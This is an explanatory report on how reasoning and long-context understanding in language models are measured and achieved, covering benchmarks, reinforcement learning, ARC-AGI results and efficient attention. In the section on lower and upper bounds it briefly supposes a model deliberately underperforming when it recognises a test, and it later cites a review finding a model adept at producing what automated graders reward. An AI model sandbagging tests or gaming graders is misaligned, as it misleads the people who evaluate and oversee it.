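# Reasoning and long-context understanding in large language models, and the difficulty of measuring them

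## What do reasoning and long context mean, and how is a capability measured?

Reasoning and long-context understanding are two abilities of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Reasoning here means working out an answer in steps. Long-context understanding means using a very long input, such as a complete case file or all the code of a large program. Developers and their customers mostly rely on tests to find out how good a model is at each.

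### Tokens, attention and the context window

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. To produce an answer, software picks one of the likely pieces, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers train a model by running it on an enormous body of text and adjusting its billions of internal numbers so that its predictions come closer to what actually came next. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on the inner workings of these models, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider it an open puzzle how such simple training produces the ability to solve problems in several steps.

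A token is a piece of text that can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. Spaces matter, so "red" at the start of a text and "red" after a space may be different tokens. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters or three quarters of a word per token. The ratio differs in other languages, and two models from the same company can split the same text differently. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned customers that the same input could use up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

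The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once, including its own output. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory", as distinct from the text used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of a million tokens, with the same limit on output. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, or 1,500 pages at 500 words a page. Many current models write out private working before they answer, which also takes up space in the window. OpenAI bills this working as output although the user never sees it, so a one-line reply can use far more tokens than its length suggests.

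A mechanism called attention connects one part of the input with another. In its basic form, the model gives each earlier token a weight based on its relevance to the current token, then combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. The model can therefore connect the word "Supplier" on page 600 of a contract with the company's name on page 1, provided the name gets enough weight relative to the several hundred thousand other tokens.

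### Reasoning over a long input

People disagree about what reasoning is and whether a program that predicts tokens can do it. For measurement, it is enough to define reasoning operationally, as reaching an answer through intermediate steps, where later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Pan and colleagues define multi-step reasoning in almost the same words. They separate implicit reasoning, which happens entirely in the model's internal calculations, from explicit reasoning, in which the model writes out the steps as text, called the chain of thought.

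*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) defines the reasoning depth of a question as the length of the longest chain of dependent steps needed to answer it. For example, answering "Which film came out first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*?" requires looking up each film's release year and then comparing the two. The comparison depends on both look-ups, but the look-ups don't depend on each other, so the question has depth two. A third film would add another look-up without adding depth. Reasoning depth doesn't measure how hard each step is, so a question of depth two can be harder than one of depth five.

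This definition describes the task, but a model may reach the right answer some other way, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem. If a model's training text included a sentence comparing the two films, for example, the model could answer without comparing them itself. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment on implicit reasoning in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed direct associations of this kind between question and answer. Qin and colleagues guard against part of the problem by discarding every question that a screening model could answer without seeing the documents.

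Accepting a long input is similarly distinct from understanding it well enough to use it. Mai and Attia note in *HELM Long Context*, a public comparison of models run at Stanford, that earlier models with long windows failed even at "needle in a haystack" tests, which require finding one piece of information planted in a mass of other text. Finding a needle is also close to the minimum that anyone would want a model to do with a long input. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) proposes two further properties that make a long task hard. Scope is the minimum amount of information the task requires, and dispersion is how hard that information is to find. Dispersion increases when the information is sparse, obscure, or stated only once. A task can have large scope but low dispersion. For example, counting the syllables in a document requires every word but no searching.

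Qin and colleagues turned both ideas into numbers. Let *L* be the length of the input in tokens, *S* the number of tokens in the passages that hold the evidence, and *H* the distance from the beginning of the first such passage to the end of the last. Then

scope = *S* / *L*

dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

Dispersion under this definition is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 when all the evidence is in one block and 1 when the evidence stretches from the first token to the last. This is narrower than the original idea because it measures where the evidence is but not how obscure the wording is.

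Suppose a lawyer gives a model a thousand-page file, about 670,000 tokens, containing two supply contracts between the same companies. Page 3 defines the "Effective Date" as 1 March. Page 40 requires the supplier to deliver within thirty days of the Effective Date. On page 900, the second contract forbids delivery of the same goods before 15 April. The contracts contradict each other, although no page looks wrong on its own. If each of the three passages is 100 tokens long, the scope is less than 0.05%. The dispersion is about 0.9. The reasoning depth is three, because the model must look up the passages, work out that the deadline is 31 March, and compare that with 15 April.

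This task requires both abilities. A search for "delivery" might turn up two hundred clauses, and only the date calculation shows which two of them clash. That calculation is trivial with the three passages side by side, but impossible without the one on page 3. Such cases are common in legal text. *CRAwLeR* (2026), which covers retrieval of legal passages that refer to one another, rates its tasks as high in dispersion but not in scope. The contract file is an extreme case compared with the questions that Qin and colleagues collected from existing tests, where the median input was 103,000 tokens long and the median share of evidence was 0.66%. Their questions also mix the two kinds of difficulty. Of these questions, 65% need two or more dependent steps, and scores fell about as much with a doubling of reasoning depth as with a doubling of input length. This is a correlation within one collection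 of questions, but it suggests that length alone is a poor guide to how hard a long task is.

In this example, the scope is tiny only for someone who already knows where the contradiction is, which the formulas don't account for. If the lawyer asks whether the file contains any contradiction and it doesn't, justifying that answer requires the whole file. A thousand pages might hold 5,000 clauses, or about 12.5 million pairs that could in principle conflict. *LegalWiz* (2025) describes this work, when done by people, as slow, error-prone and often done line by line.

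### What a measurement consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Any measurement of a capability, benchmark or not, needs tasks, a ground truth, a grader and a reference point for interpreting the score.

The tasks in Mai and Attia's comparison show how varied the first part can be. In one, the model reads a long invented conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs, and has to reproduce the second poem. In others, the model answers questions about a few relevant passages mixed with irrelevant ones, and the testers can make the input as long as they like by adding more irrelevant passages. Two more tasks use English novels in which the designers changed the main characters' names, to make it harder for a model to rely on what it learned about the book in training. Mai and Attia used 100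 examples of each task, none longer than about 128,000 words, so their results concern inputs well short of the largest context windows.

Ground truth is the answer or standard that the grader checks an output against. For the tapir poems, it is certain because the right poem appears word for word in the input. For contracts, someone would ordinarily have to read everything to know the right answer, so researchers plant the errors themselves. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) deliberately alters contracts, for example by giving a term two inconsistent definitions, and records the original wording, the changed wording and the passage that the change contradicts. *LegalWiz* generates whole legal documents with contradictions inside one document or between two. This method gives certainty only about the planted errors. If a real contract already contained a contradiction that its drafters had overlooked,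 a model that correctly reported it could lose marks.

The grader can be a person, a program, a proof checker or another model. Programs cost little to run and are consistent, but they can apply rules very literally. For the tapir poems, the model must begin its answer with a given string of random characters, and a perfect copy of the poem without that string scores zero. For summaries of novels, Mai and Attia used ROUGE-L, which measures how far the words of a summary match those of a reference summary in the same order, so a good summary in different words can score badly. Scoring rules can also reward unwanted behavior. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of multiple-choice medical questions, where always guessing raises a model's score but would be harmful in a clinic.

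A score of 70% means little on its own. The most natural reference point is a human baseline, the score or completion time of people on the same tasks, but it depends on who those people are. A trainee with an afternoon and a team of contract lawyers with a month would set very different standards for the thousand-page file. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, therefore calls for developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited, and how their conditions differed from the model's. Where no human baseline is feasible, it calls for an explanation and a substitute, such as the scores of earlier models or expert judgment.

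### Lower and upper bounds

*Position* (2025) criticizes evaluations for treating scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) offers a definition drawn from philosophy, under which a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Trying is an odd notion to apply to a program, but the definition separates competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. Tests record performance, and success and failure support quite different conclusions about competence.

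A model that completes a task is capable of at least that task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's capabilities. But one success does not establish that the model would succeed reliably, and the paper cautions that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another.

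Failure on a test is poor evidence of an upper bound on what a model can do, because the model may have had bad instructions, too little room to work, or the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, meaning the software around a model that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts. The success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested.

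Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities under current methods. This may be a little strong, since repeated failure by skilled testers with good tools is surely some evidence of a limit. But nobody has a principled way to tell when the testers have tried hard enough.

The phrase "upper bound" has a second use in this literature. *Open-World Evaluations* recommends that testers look for the upper bound of what a model can achieve, meaning the best result it can get with generous help, including a person who steps in when the model runs into a website's robot check. This is a sensible thing to look for, and it differs from the average score that most benchmarks report. But in Barnett and Thiergart's terms, the best result seen so far is still a lower bound, because a later test may produce a better one.

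### The measurement problem

A test is informative only while models still fail some of its tasks and someone can still tell a right answer from a wrong one. Both conditions become harder to meet as models improve. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. It also reports a score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, which leaves much less. When all the best models score near the ceiling, a test can no longer separate them, which researchers call saturation. Harder tasks also take longer to mark, and fewer people are able to write or mark them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies which use benchmarks to show regulatory compliance should have to disclose how old and how saturated their tests are, and the credentials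 of the people who wrote the hardest questions. Disclosure would help outsiders challenge a doubtful score, but some answers would still be slow to check. A lawyer who uses a model to find contradictions in a thousand-page file can check each one it reports in a few minutes, but has to go through the whole file again to confirm that it missed none.

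## How did language models learn to reason, and how far have they come?

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it produces, whether the question is easy or hard. If it has to answer a math problem immediately, it must do all the work in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation before it answers. It also lets the model store its results, since each step becomes part of the input for the next.

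### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) showed that large models solve more problems when the prompt includes examples with the steps written out. Google's PaLM, then one of the largest models, solved 56.9% of a set of school math problems when given eight such examples before each question, compared with 17.9% when the examples gave only the answers. Smaller models gained little and often wrote fluent steps that made no sense. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) achieved much of the effect without examples. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised another model's score on the same problems from 10.4% to 40.7%.

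Neither group changed the model, so it must already have had the ability. But a model prompted like this imitates the worked solutions in its training text, and people tend to publish their solutions without their failed attempts. The training text therefore contained few examples of someone noticing a mistake and starting again.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader gives the attempt a reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. Today's reasoning models learned largely from problems whose answers a program can check, either by comparing a final math answer with the known one or by running code against a set of tests. Nobody has to read the steps, so a developer can run millions of attempts.

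OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. On that year's AIME, a 15-question competition exam for strong American high school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed little about the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In one experiment, it took a model with no previous training of this kind and rewarded it only for right answers and for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought grew much longer during training, and it began to go back over its own work, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of doing so. It also mixed languages within a single chain, which made the steps harder to read but didn't lower its reward.

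DeepSeek's method compares a model's attempts with each other. The model answers the same question several times, and the program gives each answer a reward *r*. Each answer then gets an advantage,

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes 8 answers, of which 2 are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. A limit on the size of each update stops the model from changing too much at once.

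This formula gives a correct answer more weight when correct answers are rarer. If only 1 of the 8 answers is right, that answer's advantage is about +2.65, but if 7 are right, each correct answer gets only about +0.38. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves.

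Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a mistake on line 9 happens to cancel out a mistake on line 3, training reinforces both. Training over many attempts should partly correct this, since sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones. But a model can still learn to get right answers without learning to give valid arguments for them.

### Spending more computation on each question

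Developers can also get better answers from a model without further training by using more computation to answer each question, which is called test-time compute. For example, they can let the model write a longer chain of thought, or run several attempts in parallel and select one of the answers.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For a model that is right a quarter of the time, 8 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one right answer. Picking out a right answer is trivial if a program can check the answers. Otherwise it is difficult, and the usual methods are to take the most common answer or have another model score the candidates. If 2 of the 8 answers are right, taking the most common answer works when the 6 wrong answers are all different but fails when 3 of them agree.

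OpenAI used both methods with o1. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its AIME score from 74% to 83%, and having a trained scoring model choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found limits to these methods. On math problems where no program checked the answers, voting and scoring stopped helping after a few hundred attempts, even though the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising. On a test of repairing real software, where automated tests could identify the successful repairs, an open model fixed 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts.

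### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k. Given *n* attempts at a problem, of which *c* are right, they estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For 8 attempts with 2 right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

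This measure is central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts, because they occasionally solved problems that the trained models never did. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

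A made-up example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 95% of attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 has risen from 11% to 47.5%. But average pass@200 has fallen from about 99% to 50%, because 200 attempts at B would almost certainly have included at least one success before training. The advantage formula allows this loss because B contributes nothing to training when all 8 attempts at it fail, and updates for other problems can then eliminate the rare successful approach.

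One reply is that some of the original models' successes were luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with a few hundred attempts has many chances to reach the right number through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if another model judged its steps to be correct too. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts. Another reply is that the models in the comparison hadn't trained for long enough. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

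These replies persuasively limit the original finding to particular models and training methods, but they don't overturn it. The loss of variety that Yue and colleagues measured is a drawback for anyone who plans to run hundreds of attempts. Using very large values of *k* to decide what a model "can already do" is also problematic, because a model that gives every token at least a tiny probability would eventually write any proof. For someone who gets one answer and can't easily check it, raising the success rate from 2% to 95% is as useful as adding a new ability.

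### Why long chains are fragile

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If the model finds and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, and the 100-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time. This improvement is why checking earlier work is worth the extra tokens.

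*LongCoT* tests reasoning of this length with 2,500 expert-written problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short input and an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes a network of dependent steps that runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Because the input is short, a model can't fail by missing a detail in a long document. The designers also made each step easy enough for the best models to solve on its own, so that failures would come from the length of the reasoning. At release, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.1%.

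Those scores belong to models from late 2025, several releases behind the best models of December 2026. Models can also get such scores with quite high accuracy per step. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would solve a 100-step problem only 13% of the time. A low total score on LongCoT could therefore come from occasional slips, poor planning across the whole problem, or both.

The same ambiguity affects the debate over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could gradually increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models without a long chain of thought matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles, but the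 reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had room for longer ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of basic limits on the models' reasoning.

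Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). A 15-disk tower takes 32,767 moves, and writing them all out would exceed the models' 64,000-token limit. Some answers included a note that the model was stopping because the list was too long. Models did well when asked instead for a program that would print the moves. Lawsen also pointed out that the Apple study's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travelers and a boat for three have no solution, so every model was bound to fail them. He later described his reply as a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged mistakes in it, but the river-crossing objection is correct.

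The output limit explains less of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. The models were already failing at about 10 disks, which take 1,023 moves and should fit in 64,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated both puzzles in response to these objections. When given only solvable river crossings, the models succeeded on instances with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at around eight disks, even when allowed to solve the puzzle in stages.

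Small error rates would produce much of this collapse. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would complete the 10-disk tower only 36% of the time, and at 99% almost never. This also fits the finding that giving models the correct procedure didn't help, because they could still make mistakes in carrying it out. Small error rates don't explain why the models in the Apple study wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

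Meyerson and colleagues tested the error-rate explanation fairly directly in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They had a small model solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The software called the model separately for each move, sampled repeated answers, and chose among them by vote. Every move was correct. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, the experiment shows that a model can carry out a very long procedure with enough error correction, but not whether it could have found the procedure itself. More recent models have also had to work out the rules on two puzzle tests, where scores have risen very quickly.

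### Two puzzle tests, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system solves puzzles unlike those it has seen before. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of small colored grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule, such as recoloring each shape according to its number of holes, and apply it to a new grid with every cell correct. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By December 2025, the best commercial model on its own was Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a result from ARC Prize that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

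Small teams made similar progress with far less hardware. ARC Prize also runs a competition in which entries must run offline within strict computing limits. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entry, a system built on an open model, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several agents independently write and test candidate programs for transforming the grids, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This is parallel sampling with selection, made easier because each program can first be run on the example pairs.

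Another entry, a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% after its makers trained it from scratch, Faisal reports. That is close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier, yet such a small model is unlikely to have much general reasoning ability. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch paper for the next test, acknowledges that it becomes easier to train models specifically for a fixed set of puzzles, even a carefully built one. The rise from 3% to 95.8% probably overstates how much general reasoning improved, though nobody knows by how much.

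ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to experiment to learn how the game works, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there, usually over several levels. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. This baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

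At the launch in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. In July, OpenAI was puzzled to find that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on these games. Its researchers traced much of the problem to the software around the model. After each move, the official setup deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part of it. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, with less and less of its history. OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and summarized older material instead of deleting it, a technique called compaction. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

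ARC Prize now reports two scores, one from a standard setup and one from an adapted setup. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the company's own features for keeping reasoning and condensing long histories. The scores in the table come from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for GPT-6 Astra, and from Faisal for the rest.

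| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap to the software, or harness. The software does account for the gap, but it contains no method for solving the games. It only lets the model keep what it has already worked out, and older models with similar help did much worse. The standard score is better for comparing companies because every model plays under the same conditions, but the adapted score is closer to what customers get and is better evidence of what the model can do.

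More reasoning doesn't help GPT-6 Astra equally in every setup. Users can set how much the model reasons before it acts. According to ARC Prize, its standard score was 17.5% at the "low" setting, 38.6% at "medium" and 62.7% at the maximum. At "none" it scored 35.2%, twice its score at "low", possibly because a model that does no private reasoning puts more of its thinking in its visible notes, which carry over to the next move. The maximum setting also cost less overall than "none", at about $26,000 against $50,000. In the adapted setup, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores generally level off as models get more time to think.

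ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than models, even once models could finish the games. In the adapted setup at its maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote its notes on object positions and each game's rules in a compact code of its own. In a separate experiment, where it could write and run programs, it built a maze solver for one game and extended it to handle guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize excludes that experiment from the human comparison because the people had no such tools.

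Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that this is a real advance. He has long criticized language models and argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, and he was pleased to see a language model building them. He mainly questions how robust the ability is, and he expects it to be strongest in fields where answers can be verified. ARC Prize partly agrees. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true of a job or a scientific problem.

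### Reasoning at the research frontier

Mathematics also has definite answers, but nobody yet knows the solutions to its open problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with known answers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which independent mathematicians verified the next day.

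The proof was a joint effort. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the proof doesn't establish that Claude would have succeeded without an expert to guide it. But it required ability well beyond what a school math test or a grid puzzle could have revealed, and no one could have looked up the answer.

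Other kinds of judgment have improved less. Mowshowitz reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month and found that it could solve extremely hard problems but often struggled to work out what the user wanted. He also found it very good at producing what an automated grader would reward. Training on checkable answers could plausibly cause this, since a program can check whether a number is right much more easily than whether the model has understood the request.

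## How can a model take in a million tokens?

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA models accepted at most 2,048 tokens, or about three pages. The lawyer's thousand-page file would have been more than 300 times too long. The leading models now accept the whole file and more. This required attention that takes less computation, far more efficient use of memory, and a way to extend the method models use to represent word order to longer texts.

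### Why long inputs are expensive

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To work out how relevant an earlier token is to the current one, the model multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, which gives a score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses the weights to average the values. In symbols,

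attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, *d* is the number of entries in each key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights.

The model scores every token against every token before it, so *N* tokens require about *N*²/2 scores. That is half a million scores for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens. Each layer has many attention "heads" working in parallel, and each head computes its own set of scores. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to length, so attention's share rises from a small part of the total for a short question to most of it for a very long one.

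Memory is the other obstacle. For each new token of its answer, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens again. Recomputing them would be wasteful, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number. Each token takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

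where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens take up about 328 gigabytes. The A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, has at most 80 gigabytes of main memory, so the cache for one conversation would need five of them, with little room left for the model itself. The chips also have to read the whole cache for every new token. At 2 terabytes a second each, five chips would need about 33 milliseconds, which caps the answer at 30 tokens a second even if the arithmetic took no time.

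### Computing attention in blocks

Attention software used to calculate the full table of scores and write it to the chip's main memory. For a million tokens, that table has a trillion entries and takes up 2 terabytes for a single head. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing it by processing the input in blocks that fit into the small, fast memory next to the chip's processors.

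The difficulty is that softmax divides each exponentiated score by a total over all the tokens, which the software doesn't know until it has seen every block. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running total. For each query, it records the largest score so far, *m*₁, and the sum of the exponentials relative to that score, *ℓ*₁. When the next block brings its own *m*₂ and *ℓ*₂, the new total is

*ℓ* = *e*^(*m*₁ − *m*) *ℓ*₁ + *e*^(*m*₂ − *m*) *ℓ*₂

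where *m* is the larger of *m*₁ and *m*₂. The software rescales its partial average of the values in the same way, and after the last block it has the exact answer.

In a test with 1,024 tokens on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard method but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3. It took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The extra memory it needs grows in proportion to the input's length. The arithmetic and the traffic to and from main memory still grow with the square of the length, though *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that the constant factor for the traffic is far smaller.

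Since the blocks can come in any order, several machines can also share them. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023) arranges the machines in a ring. Each machine keeps the queries for its own stretch of text and passes a block of keys and values to the next machine while still computing with that block. After a full round, each machine has compared its queries with every key. The transfers add no time as long as the computing takes longer than the sending. With 32 A100s, a model with 7 billion parameters could train on sequences of about 4 million tokens. That is 32 times the 128,000 tokens possible with the best earlier method, a gain equal to the number of chips. Ring attention removes the memory limit as long as one can keep adding machines, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of computation.

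### Shrinking the cache

The sum above already assumes grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. If the model had 64 query heads, each with its own keys and values, the cache would take up 2.6 terabytes. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, converted a large Google model to this shared design by averaging its existing key and value heads within each group, then training it for another 5% of its original steps. With 8 groups, its average score on summarization, translation and question answering went from 47.2 to 47.1, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28. Sharing a single set among all the heads was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, but lowered the score to 46.6. None of the inputs was longer than 2,048 tokens, so these tests didn't measure how sharing affects performance on long documents.

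DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses further by storing one short list of numbers per token in place of the keys and values of all the heads. According to *UNIQUE* (2026), this uses about as little memory as a single shared head while letting the model express more than grouped queries do. *HySparse2* (2026) lists three more ways to save memory: merging neighboring tokens into one entry, sharing entries between layers, and storing each number with fewer bits.

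### Skipping most of the comparisons

Sparse attention compares each query with a small selection of the earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that combines this with merging tokens. In about half of its layers, the model merges the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry. A small component called the indexer gives each entry a quick relevance score, and only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries go into the full attention calculation. For a million-token input, that is 0.4% of the 250,000 entries. The layers in between merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all of the roughly 7,800 entries. Every layer also uses the latest 128 tokens unmerged, since nearby text is usually the most relevant.

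At a million tokens, the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, which already used sparse attention. DeepSeek estimates that the cache is about 2% of the size that the common layout with 8 key-value heads would need. But the indexer still has to score all 250,000 entries for every new token, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, although each comparison takes much less computation.

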